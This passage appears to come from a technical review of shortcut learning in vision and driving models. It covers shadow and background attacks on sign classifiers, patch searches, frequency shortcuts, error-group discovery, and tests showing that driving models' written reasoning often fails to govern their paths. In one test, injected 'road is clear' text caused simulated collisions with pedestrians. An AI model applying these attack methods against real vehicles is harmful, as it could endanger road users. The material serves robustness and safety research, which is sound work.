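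Synthetic images make a sign's surroundings easier to control. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) provides 105,500 computer-generated images of 211 types of German traffic sign. Each image comes with a record of the environment and camera effects, and a mask that separates the sign from its background. A tester can use the records to measure how strongly environment and sign type are associated, then use the masks to swap backgrounds as Xiao and colleagues did.

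A count of changed answers on signs is more useful with a record of what each answer changed to, because some errors are more dangerous than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives the example of a speed limit of 20 read as 70, which could make a car speed up dangerously. Confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing matters less, because both signs tell the driver to be careful.

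Shadows can cause such errors without anyone touching the sign. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) darkened a triangular area in images of signs to 43% of its original lightness, the average for real shadows in a separate collection of images. They then used a search procedure to move the triangle to a position that changed the classifier's answer, which succeeded for 98% of the test signs in LISA, an American dataset, and 90% in GTSRB, a German one. They also cast a real shadow on an American 25 mph sign, and a classifier misread it in every frame of a video, usually as 35 mph.

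These percentages describe the worst shadow the search could find, so they give little indication of how often an ordinary tree shadow causes an error. They show that the classifiers depended on patterns of brightness that a shadow can disrupt, but not that shadows are a shortcut in the sense used for MonoDepth. In KITTI, a dark strip predicted an obstacle, whereas nothing suggests that shadows in the sign datasets predict a sign's meaning. Training on signs with random shadows helped, but the search still succeeded for 59% of the LISA signs and 74% of the GTSRB signs. *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022) proposes a different defence.

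*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) extends the idea to lane markings. These seem a natural place to look for the problem because the edge of a long shadow, like that of a painted line, is a straight boundary between light and dark. A fair test would compare a shadow running along the lane with one of equal size and darkness running across it.

### Why a reliability problem is also a security problem

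The reliability risk from a misleading scene depends mainly on how often the scene occurs. If one sign in 100,000 has a shadow in exactly the wrong place, the error may be too rare to affect a benchmark score. It is still a security risk, because an attacker can create the scene on purpose.

Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy was 6 to 22 percentage points lower with random backgrounds than with fitting ones. The measured effect was much larger when they searched for a misleading background for each object, as they found one that fooled the classifier for 87.5% of the objects.

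An attacker doesn't need to understand the network. The search by Zhong and colleagues used only the classifier's confidence in each answer. Natural-looking changes are also hard to guard against, since a passer-by has no reason to report a shadow on a sign. Testing randomly chosen edits estimates the risk from ordinary conditions, but an engineer who has to consider attackers also needs a separate search for the worst case.

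### When context is good evidence

The main objection to all these tests is that context is useful and people rely on it too. Xiao and colleagues accept this, noting that the background may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. A pedestrian 100 metres away may be only a few pixels wide, and a detector that ignored the crossing beneath the pedestrian would lose useful information.

A made-up example shows how much weight context should get. Suppose a smudge is four times as likely to appear when the object is a pedestrian as when it is a post. At a crossing, where pedestrians and posts are equally common, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of a pedestrian, a probability of 80%. Away from crossings, where posts are 20 times as common as pedestrians, the odds are 4 to 20, a probability of 17%. The detector should be less confident there, although a planner should still slow down for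 a 17% chance of a pedestrian.

If the person is close and clearly visible, the image might be 1,000 times as likely if the object is a pedestrian as if it is a post. The probability of a pedestrian is then 99.9% at the crossing and 98% away from it, so context should make almost no difference once the object is clear.

Reliance on context becomes a fault when it outweighs clear visual evidence of the object. People also take longer to recognise objects in unexpected places, as Rosenfeld and colleagues note, but they do recognise them. For a driving network, detecting an elephant in a living room is less important than handling unusual but real scenes, such as a pedestrian crossing mid-block or walking along a motorway after a breakdown.

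This fault is hard to detect from an average score. If 2% of the pedestrians in a test set are away from any crossing, a detector that misses half of them loses only one percentage point. The tester in the hypothetical crossing experiment could look for the fault by counting changed answers separately for near and distant pedestrians. If the detector misses only distant pedestrians when the stripes are removed, it could be making reasonable use of context, but if it misses one ten metres away for that reason, it is relying on a shortcut.

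## Searching for shortcuts that nobody has suspected

An experimenter who edits the shadows or surroundings in an image already suspects that the network relies on them. Several methods can identify possible shortcuts that nobody has suspected, by pointing to a region of the image or a group of failures with something in common. To confirm a shortcut, the experimenter still has to change that region or common feature and check whether the output changes.

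### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives every pixel a score for its influence on one output. The best-known discovery made with such maps comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined two image classifiers trained on the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. A neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small local patterns, both recognised horses well.

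The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score for "horse" back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit divides the points it receives among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to its activity. For example, if a unit receives 10 points and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they get 7.5 and 2.5 points. The points that reach the pixels add up to the original score.

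The highest scores were on the horse and its rider for the neural network, but in the bottom left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag there naming the photograph's source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" answer but hardly affected the neural network. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from car to horse. The map suggested where to look, and these edits showed that the classifier was using the tag.

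### Clustering many maps

Examining maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering, which links each map to those most like it and looks for sets with few links between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues from this calculation to judge how many well-separated clusters there are. A large jump between successive values is a sign of clear separation.
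5. Look at examples from each cluster and work out what they share.
6. Add or remove that feature in some images and see whether the answer changes.

This produced four clusters for the horse pictures. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, and on hurdles and other signs of horse riding in another. The other two involved the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures.

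The procedure also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when examining the maps for all 20 classes. The network needed square images, so the experimenters had padded the borders. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

The computation takes only one forward and one backward pass per image, but it requires access to the model's internals. The method compares maps location by location, which is probably why the same tag ended up in two clusters. This makes it better suited to a tag that stays in one corner than to the shadow under a car, which moves around the frame with the car. Nearly every car in KITTI has a shadow, so the maps might not split into groups with and without one. The method is also less suited to a learned constant such as the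 camera's height, which doesn't correspond to any particular pixels.

### Do people notice an unknown shortcut?

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a conspicuous tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether post hoc explanations reliably detect shortcuts when the tester doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) to one class.

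A test confirmed that the networks relied on the cue. Adding the cue to images that the networks had assigned to other classes switched their answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for control networks.

They then computed maps using four attribution methods, which did not include layer-wise relevance propagation, and compared them using a similarity score. Unrelated images score close to 0, and scores above 0.75 count as very similar. For networks that relied on the hospital tag in hand X-rays, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map highlighting only the tag. Maps from control networks, which did not rely on the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog photographs, the control networks' maps scored between 0.73 and 0.81. A tester could easily have concluded that these networks relied on the tag too.

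The methods struggled with the blurred background even when the experimenters knew about it. They also did not clearly reveal an unknown tag when the tester had only images without it. On hand X-rays without the tag, maps from affected and control networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. The maps from those three methods did differ, but maps from two separately trained networks would probably differ somewhat anyway. In practice, a tester also has no control network to compare with.

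Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some were told about possible spurious cues. The table gives their median ratings for a classifier that relied on a spurious cue, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation provided | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
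|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only the informed group using named concepts rejected the classifier. The named-concept method measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the tester chooses, so it can't find a cue the tester hasn't thought of.

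Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). They replaced the human judge with a classifier trained to tell whether an explanation came from a network with a shortcut. For each artificial cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, and kept 30 of each for testing. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time using attribution maps and 80% to 89% using lists of influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. Attribution maps from images in the cue's class were informative even when the cue was absent.

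An explanation can therefore contain evidence of a shortcut even if people looking at it don't notice. This qualifies the finding by Adebayo and colleagues but doesn't yet provide a practical test. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate judge for each cue, using networks known to rely on that cue. They did not show that a judge trained on stripes would detect reliance on shadows, and training 200 driving networks to build a single judge would be very expensive.

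### What a probe can and cannot show

A network can also contain information that its output doesn't depend on. A probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, can detect information whether or not the network uses it.

Suppose one layer of a network that estimates distance outputs two numbers, one for an object's height in the frame and one for the darkness of the ground beneath it. If the rest of the network multiplies the darkness by zero, a probe can still read it perfectly, but changing it would never affect the estimated distance. Similarly, when Zou and Marttinen tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe identified the closer object far more reliably than the model's own answers did. So detecting a hazard with a probe in a driving model doesn't show that the hazard affects the planned path.

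A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's internal signals, can detect information that the network doesn't use. To show that the network uses it, the experimenter has to change the internal signal, or the feature in the image, and measure the effect on the output. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the classifier may miss information stored in a complicated form. Probes are of limited use for finding unsuspected shortcuts, because the experimenter must first choose a feature and label examples of it.

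### A simpler network as a stand-in

An experimenter can train a simpler network on the same data as a complicated one and test whether the two share weaknesses, instead of explaining the complicated one. Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues did this in *Patch Shortcuts* (2021) with A2D2, a driving dataset from Audi. The task was to decide whether an image contained a car. They labeled images with at least 2% car pixels "car" and those with at most 0.3% "no car", and discarded the rest.

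The network under test was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with 97.5% accuracy. The stand-in was a BagNet, which scores each small patch of an image separately and averages the scores. It can't combine evidence from distant parts of the image, so each patch's contribution to the answer is known exactly. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels in images of 100 by 160, the BagNet still reached 97.0%.

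The search had three steps:

1. Take the patches with the top 1% of BagNet scores for "car".
2. Discard those that contain any part of a car, according to the dataset's segmentation labels.
3. Copy each remaining patch to 198 positions in its own image, one at a time, and check whether the ResNet-50 changes its answer to "car".

Many of the selected patches came from vegetation, buildings or obstacles beside the road. Examples included rubbish bins and a kerb. Pasting them raised the ResNet-50's error rate on car-free images from 10% to 20%. Because pasting creates artificial edges, Rosenzweig and colleagues also tried three kinds of control patch:

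| Pasted patch | Average number of positions, out of 198, where the ResNet-50 wrongly answered "car" |
|---|---|
| Selected by the BagNet | 20.6 |
| Ordinary car-free patch | 11.9 |
| Selected patch, replaced by its average colour | 8.0 |
| Selected patch, with its pixels shuffled | 5.3 |

Editing artefacts therefore explain some, but not most, of the errors. The comparison with ordinary patches is the most useful because both kinds are intact pieces of street scenes. The selected patches worked in nearly nine more positions, so the stand-in had found something that also influenced the full network. Patches had the most effect low in the frame, especially in the oncoming lane, and almost none above street level, so the ResNet-50 was combining the patch with its position.

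An attacker could use the same procedure, which requires the training data and the ability to query the network but no access to its internals. The attacker could search for the most effective patch and position, then try to reproduce it with a poster or an object beside the road. Rosenzweig and colleagues used unaltered patches, so an optimised patch would probably work better. However, they only edited small digital images for a deliberately simple task, and did not show that a printed patch would fool a detector on a real car.

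A BagNet can reveal only local cues, so it could not reveal a rule based on the camera's height or one that compares parts of a scene that are far apart. It might also miss the shadow under a car, because many patches containing the shadow would include part of the car, and the second step would discard them.

### Frequency shortcuts

Some cues are spread across the whole image and are hard to see. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, called frequencies, each with its own width and direction. Wide stripes represent gradual changes in brightness, and narrow ones represent fine detail. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these patterns that a network relies on to recognise a class.

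Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), searched for such shortcuts in networks trained on ten ImageNet classes:

1. Remove one frequency from the images of a class and measure how much the network's loss rises.
2. Repeat this for every frequency and keep the 5% whose removal raises the loss most.
3. Reduce the test images of all ten classes to those frequencies and classify them.
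4. Suspect a shortcut if the network still recognises many images of the original class and also assigns many other images to it.

With only the zebra frequencies left, a ResNet-18 recognised 80% of the zebras. It also labelled 11.8% of the other images as zebras, up from 0.2% before filtering. Stripes are good evidence of a zebra, so the fact that a few frequencies are sufficient doesn't prove that relying on them is bad. But it fails on zebra-patterned clothes. One of the networks classified a person wearing them as a zebra with 99.8% confidence.

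The main test for harm is less convincing. It used drawings, toys and other depictions of related classes, with horses in place of zebras. The ResNet-18 labelled only 3% of the horses as zebras, which counted as a failure to generalise from shape, although not labelling a horse as a zebra seems reasonable.

Changing the training images could replace one frequency shortcut with another. Training on images repainted in other styles largely removed the zebra shortcut. But when only the Siamese cat frequencies were left in images of other classes, the network trained on repainted images labelled 55% of them as Siamese cats, compared with 4% for the original network.

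Removing frequencies one at a time can miss their joint effect, because if two frequencies carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore tested random combinations of frequencies. They divided the spectrum into large blocks, kept a random 60% of them and measured the loss for each class. They then searched within the best combinations using smaller blocks. After six rounds, about 4.7% of the spectrum (0.6⁶) was left.

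The search took 220 hours on one graphics processor for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, against an estimated 8,500 hours for the older method. Both convolutional networks and transformers had learned frequency shortcuts. These shortcuts often helped on new test sets that preserved the original textures, but hurt on sketches and other artistic renderings. An out-of-distribution test can therefore miss a shortcut if the new images still contain the cue.

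Neither study used driving data. CARLA would be a good place to try the method because of its small set of textures.

### Grouping the errors

Another approach looks for subsets of the data where a network makes mistakes unusually often, such as night scenes, rain or unusual vehicles. It requires only the network's outputs and the correct answers. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. The first clusters the failures by visual similarity and then describes each cluster. The second labels every image with attributes and then searches for combinations with high error rates.

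Clusters can be hard to interpret. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) tried three clustering methods on a classifier that often failed to recognise people wearing hats. The top cluster from one method, DOMINO, contained 64% of the missed people, which made it too broad to suggest a cause.

Their own method starts with a list of attributes, such as age, clothing colour and blur. CLIP, the model trained on images paired with text, assigns these attributes to each pedestrian, and a search program finds combinations of up to two with high error rates. CLIP makes mistakes, so the experimenters checked 60 examples of each label by hand and used the results to correct the error rates. If CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the corrected error rate for an attribute is

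(e₁ × q + e₀ × (p − 1)) / (p + q − 1),

where e₁ is the error rate among pedestrians given the label, e₀ is the rate among the others, p is the share of given labels that are right, and q is the share of the others who really lack the attribute. Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians labelled as wearing dark clothes and 10% of the rest, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9. The corrected rate for dark clothes is (0.18 − 0.02) / 0.7, or about 23%. Mislabelled pedestrians had made the problem look smaller than it was.

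On BDD100K, the method found a group containing 14% of the pedestrians, for whom a detector's corrected error rate was 22%, compared with about 6% overall. For a segmentation network on Cityscapes, the corresponding group contained 9% of the pedestrians and had an error rate of 10%, compared with 1.5% overall. The descriptions of the weakest groups repeatedly involved occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour. Low contrast may be part of the cause, because BDD100K has many night scenes and Cityscapes has many grey ones.

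Because the search finds correlations, these groups can't separate skin colour from lighting. The labels are also unreliable in places. CLIP was right about only around 55% of the Cityscapes pedestrians it labelled as dark-skinned. Gannamaneni and colleagues also found that CLIP's mistakes were sometimes related to the detector's, which makes the correction less accurate.

Their method can find only combinations of attributes that someone has listed. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write the list. One model proposes hypotheses about what causes failures from a description of the task, and adds others based on captions of sample images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis, such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck". GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if errors are more common among objects that fit it better.

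They tested this on over 12,000 images from KITTI and two other datasets, in which experts had defined 21 kinds of detection failure. For each kind, they took the ten objects that the method ranked highest and checked how many belonged to it. On average, 73% did, compared with 63% for *HiBug2*. The program rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, and it had too few examples to assess cars hidden behind trees.

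Unlike a real search, the benchmark didn't require the method to deal with unexplained errors, because Zhang and colleagues replaced all mistakes outside the expert-defined groups with correct answers.

Hypotheses based only on the task description scored 62% by themselves, while those based on captions scored 21%. Most of the success came from problems that a language model could guess without images. Such guesses are useful to a tester who hasn't thought of these problems, but they are weaker evidence that the method can find quirks specific to one dataset.

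Grouping errors also finds a shortcut only if the shortcut causes errors in the test data. If every test car has a shadow, the errors cannot include a group of cars without shadows. These methods are therefore worth running on data from other cities, cameras and weather as well as on the original test set.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what the tester needs and how much a positive result establishes:

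| Method | What must be known beforehand | Access needed | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attribution map | No particular cue, but the image should contain it | Usually the network's internals | These pixels may have influenced this output |
| Clustered attribution maps | The class to examine | Internals and many images | The network may use the same image region in a group of images |
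| Patch-based stand-in | Where the objects are in each image | Training data and the tested network's outputs | A patch without the object can change the answer |
| Frequency search | The correct classes | Outputs for many filtered images | A few frequencies are enough to recognise a class |
| Error groups from listed attributes | The attributes to check | Outputs and correct answers | Errors are more common with these attributes |
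| Error groups from generated hypotheses | A description of the task | Outputs, correct answers and a vision-language model | Errors become more common as the description fits better |
| Probe | The feature to look for, with labelled examples | Internal activity | The network contains information about the feature |

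## Testing whether a visible hazard changes the driving plan

A driving model can contain information about a hazard and still plan a path straight into it. Comparing the model's plans for two inputs can reveal this if the inputs differ only in the hazard and the car's recent motion is the same in both.

Recorded drives rarely allow this comparison, because human drivers seldom keep driving fast towards a stopped obstacle. Suppose a driver travelling at 10 metres per second sees a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead and brakes steadily to stop 5 metres short of it. By the time the lorry is 20 metres away, the car has slowed to about 5 metres per second. A planner that continues this slowdown will stop in the right place without detecting the lorry.

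In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) found only a handful of nuScenes frames in which a moving car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed. They also collected 273 moments from NVIDIA's recordings in which a stationary object was 8 to 45 metres ahead. Most were cars parked at the kerb, and none required braking. The model they tested, Alpamayo 1.5, planned a path into the object in only 2.5% of samples, so these recordings would have made it look safe.

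### Matched pairs with and without an obstacle

The experimenters built matched pairs of scenes in CARLA. One scene in each pair has a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead, and the other has an empty road. Both scenes have the same location, camera positions and motion history for the car.

Alpamayo 1.5 is a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. It writes a short explanation of what the car should do, then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. Different noise gives a different path, so the experimenters sampled six paths for each scene.

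Cercola and colleagues ask three questions about an unsafe path:

1. Availability: is the hazard present in the model's internal representation?
2. Sufficiency: can the model produce a safe path when it is given the stopping constraint directly?
3. Authority: does changing the hazard, and nothing else, change the path enough?

A model that doesn't represent the hazard needs better perception, and one that can't generate a braking path needs a better path generator. If the model represents the hazard and can generate a safe path, but the hazard has too little effect on the planned path, the model has what Cercola and colleagues call a perception-action binding gap.

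The model's visual features contained clear information about the hazard in the CARLA scenes. A linear probe on those features separated scenes with an obstacle from empty ones with an area under the curve of 0.998, meaning it would score the obstacle scene higher in 99.8% of random pairs with one scene of each kind.

Of the planned paths, 58.1% entered the space occupied by the obstacle, and at six further sites 65.0% did. When the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away, every scene produced such paths. At 8 metres, most paths slowed almost to a stop, but too late to avoid the obstacle.

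### Letting the model drive

These results were open-loop, so the model might have corrected itself as it got closer. The experimenters checked this in AlpaSim, a simulator that can replay reconstructions of real drives. They placed a stationary car 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes and let the model replan repeatedly. Front collisions rose from about a quarter of the scenes to about four-fifths, although gentle braking would have been enough to avoid hitting the car. The model crashed in 13 of the 18 scenes that it had driven without a front collision before the car was added.

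An inserted car can look unnatural, so the experimenters also used vehicles that were already in the recordings. In one version of each scene the vehicle ahead drove on, and in the other it stopped at a position it had occupied in the recording. The model never hit the moving vehicle, but it hit the stopped one in 13 of the 24 scenes where avoiding it required braking. The model had slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the version where the vehicle drove on, so the hazard had some effect, but too little to prevent these collisions.

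### What the planned path follows instead

Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time to find out what determined the path. On 120 ordinary clips, removing the motion history changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. On another 120 clips, which NVIDIA had flagged for unusual events such as roadworks, the ratio was about twelve. The gap between the two inputs was much smaller for steering.

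The twelvefold ratio is weaker evidence than the matched pairs because, like the test of VAD's speed input, it partly reflects a planner's legitimate use of the car's own speed. In the 273 recorded moments, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but not with the distance to the object (0.009), which is reasonable when most of the objects are parked at the kerb. But in the matched pairs, the obstacle was in the way, so the model should have responded to it.

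Together, the experiments meet the three conditions for a shortcut, at least in simulation. Recent motion predicts a human driver's path well, the model's path closely follows that motion, and the model crashes when a stopped obstacle appears but the motion history shows no braking.

### Correcting the path while the model generates it

Cercola and colleagues then tested whether the model could produce a safe path at all. They left its weights unchanged and added a correction to each step of path generation:

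x_new = x + Δt × v(x) − η × ∇E(x).

Here x is the unfinished path, Δt × v(x) is the model's own adjustment, and E is a penalty. The gradient ∇E points in the direction that raises the penalty fastest, so subtracting it moves the path towards a lower penalty. η sets the strength of the correction.

The penalty rises mainly when the path goes beyond a safe stopping distance:

d_safe = d − l − L − b,

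where d is the distance to the obstacle's centre, l is half its length, L is the distance from the car's reference point to its front bumper, and b is a safety margin. For an obstacle centred 20 metres ahead, with l = 2, L = 4 and b = 1, the car's reference point should stop after 13 metres. The correction adds about 4 milliseconds to a planning step that takes 2.3 seconds.

| Test | Without correction | With exact obstacle geometry |
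|---|---|---|
| Paths entering the obstacle, first six sites | 58.1% | 14.5% |
| Paths entering the obstacle, six further sites | 65.0% | 6.0% |
| Paths shorter than 8 metres, first six sites | 20.1% | 76.4% |
| Collisions in the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking | 13 | 0 |

At the first six sites, all the remaining intrusions occurred with the obstacle 8 metres away, where a car or lorry left no room to stop. So about a quarter of the original intrusions were probably unavoidable, and the rest were avoidable.

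The result rules out the explanation that the model can't generate a braking path. The correction fades out towards the end of generation, and the model's own final adjustments did not undo the stop. This counts against the objection that a strong enough push would force a short path out of any generator.

The corrected paths also correlated much more with the obstacle's distance (0.678) than with speed (0.177), but this is nearly guaranteed because the penalty includes that distance. The correction also does not amount to good driving. It was always on in the closed-loop test, and the car's closest approach to the stopped vehicle was typically about 18 metres.

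A system on the road would have to determine for itself when to brake and where to stop. The experimenters trained small networks to estimate the obstacle's presence and distance from Alpamayo's own visual features, then used these estimates in the correction. The best version reduced intrusions at the further sites from 65.0% to 11.7% without shortening the paths on empty roads. This is better evidence than the 0.998 result that the hazard information is available in the visual features, because stopping safely requires knowing how far away the obstacle is as well as whether it is there.

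These readers did not work on AlpaSim's images without retraining. After retraining, they distinguished a vehicle from an empty road more easily than a stopped vehicle from a moving one. This leaves some doubt about the diagnosis for the closed-loop collisions, because a planner needs information that the vehicle ahead has stopped, and that information may have been partly missing or hard to extract in those scenes.

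### How far the result extends

Cercola and colleagues ran the full set of experiments on only one model, and every hazard was either simulated or moved by the experimenters. The correction's best results also depended on exact obstacle geometry.

Smaller tests covered two other models, Senna and VaVAM. Senna, which produces driving decisions in words, output a decision to slow or stop 12% of the time both with and without the hazard, although its descriptions often included the stopped vehicle. VaVAM receives video but no explicit ego status. Its paths entered obstacles less often than Alpamayo's in a test on recorded scenes, but in closed-loop tests it collided just as often as Alpamayo and usually also left the road.

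The intrusion measure can mislead. When the experimenters gave VaVAM the same frame repeatedly instead of a moving video, intrusions fell to zero because the planned paths were too short to reach the obstacle. A tester should therefore also report how far the model drives on the matching empty road.

### Does the written reasoning control the path?

When Cercola and colleagues replaced Alpamayo's written explanation with a different one, the planned distance changed less than when they altered any other input they tested. The explanation therefore may not solve the problem, because the model could write "stop for the vehicle ahead" without planning to stop.

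They also turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead so that it stood broadside across the lane. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, yet the planned path became 0.41 metres longer rather than shorter. The text can therefore change greatly with little change in the path, but this test doesn't isolate the effect of the text. Turning the vehicle also changes the image, and because a car is narrower than it is long, its nearest side may have moved slightly farther away. Most paths at this distance were also close to a stop already.

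Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, kept the images fixed and edited the reasoning text directly. They either deleted the reasoning or changed the decision in it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". To allow for changes caused by wording alone, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. The table shows how far the path moved on average, in metres.

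| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

ORION and AutoVLA depended more on the presence of text than on its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning, but rewriting the decision in the text moved its planned path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

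Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove objects that the models' explanations had cited as reasons for their actions. The new explanations no longer mentioned those objects, so the text depended on the image. However, the new paths did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text.

In unedited scenes, Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side matching the direction in its output in only 71 of the 155 cases where the output included one. The actual mismatch may be smaller, because a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still end up on the right.

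### Evidence that the text can cause a crash

*VLADriveBench* (2026) provides evidence that Alpamayo's reasoning text strongly affects its driving. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues replaced that text while the model drove in CARLA. On an empty road, text about a car ahead shortened the planned movement over the next two seconds by 0.39 metres. In closed loop these changes added up, and after 5.9 seconds the car was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

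They then put real obstacles in the road and inserted text stating that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The same text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. When the model used its own reasoning, it stopped for the obstacle every time.

The difference between open-loop and closed-loop tests explains part of the apparent disagreement. Cercola and colleagues and Manalu and colleagues measured the effect of text on a single plan, before small changes could add up.

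It is harder to explain why Alpamayo always stopped in one set of experiments and often crashed in the other. The closed-loop tests used different simulators, and Nguyen and colleagues used only four runs per condition. CARLA's images also look unlike the real footage Alpamayo was trained on. On an empty suburban road in CARLA, the model described nonexistent speed bumps and animals and got stuck in all four runs, so its reliable stopping may have been partly general hesitancy. Testing both kinds of hazard in both simulators, each with a matching empty road, would help settle this.

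With ORION, by contrast, Nguyen and colleagues found that shuffling the words in a piece of reasoning that made it brake left the effect almost unchanged. Replacing the whole text with repetitions of the word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect. ORION's stated intentions usually agreed with its actions, so its reasoning would have scored highly on a test that only compared the two. The written reasoning can itself act as a shortcut in such a model, because the planned path depends on patterns of words rather than their meaning.

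A model that answers questions about a scene correctly may still plan a poor path. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects were affecting the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The models' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their path errors (−0.1), but a sample of only 13 models could easily miss a moderate relationship.

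### Training models to reason about what might have happened

Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether an accident would have happened if a cyclist had not been there. Some developers train driving models to reason this way before choosing an action, hoping that the models will learn which objects matter.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested this on videos of accidents and ordinary driving. They trained two versions of each of five vision-language models and required one version to write counterfactual reasoning before choosing to stop, slow down or keep its speed. The table shows how adding this reasoning changed accuracy, in percentage points, for each correct action.

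| Model | Stop | Slow down | Keep speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | +5.8 | −4.3 | −10.8 |
| InternVL2-2B | +9.2 | +3.4 | −4.4 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | +7.7 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +24.0 | −1.5 | −14.2 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | +13.1 | +3.3 | −15.9 |

All five models became better at scenes that required stopping and worse at scenes that required keeping their speed, as one would expect if they had simply become more cautious. On ordinary videos without accidents, Qwen chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time with counterfactual reasoning and 25% without it. Further training with rewards for correct answers did not remove the shift in the two models that received it.

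Oh and Lee then checked whether the counterfactual reasoning made those two models focus more on the object that caused the accident. Maps of the image regions linked to each word overlapped with that object about as much in both versions. Such maps are weak evidence by themselves, so Oh and Lee also hid parts of the videos. With counterfactual reasoning, Qwen changed its decision in 52% of cases when they hid the cause, 55% when they hid an irrelevant object and 52% when they hid a patch of background. People changed their decisions far more often when the cause was hidden.

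A model that changes its answer 52% of the time when some of the background is removed may just be unstable. Running it twice on the same unedited video would show how much of that 52% is random variation. If most of it is, the test can't reveal much about which objects the model uses, but the model's decisions are still unreliable because they vary on identical input.

The shift also appeared in planned paths. Oh and Lee compared models trained with and without counterfactual data from OmniDrive, which is based on nuScenes. In scenes where the human driver moved at least half a metre sideways, the model trained without the data did so 18.9% of the time, and the model trained with it did so 5.6% of the time. Because most nuScenes driving is straight ahead, a model that avoids moving sideways can get a lower average error without understanding the scene any better. This could explain some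 of the gains that other researchers have attributed to counterfactual reasoning.

### Studies in which language helps

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes the best closed-loop case for using language. One model reasons about the scene and generates a detailed instruction, such as to slow down quickly while moving slightly right. A second model takes the instruction and the camera image and outputs the path.

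On Bench2Drive, this arrangement achieved a driving score of 88.8, compared with 85.9 for SimLingo, a similar single model. Training with written reasoning and more detailed instructions raised the score to 90.7. Because that training changed both the reasoning and the instructions, the 1.9-point gain can't be attributed to the reasoning alone. The path-generating model receives only the instruction, not the reasoning.

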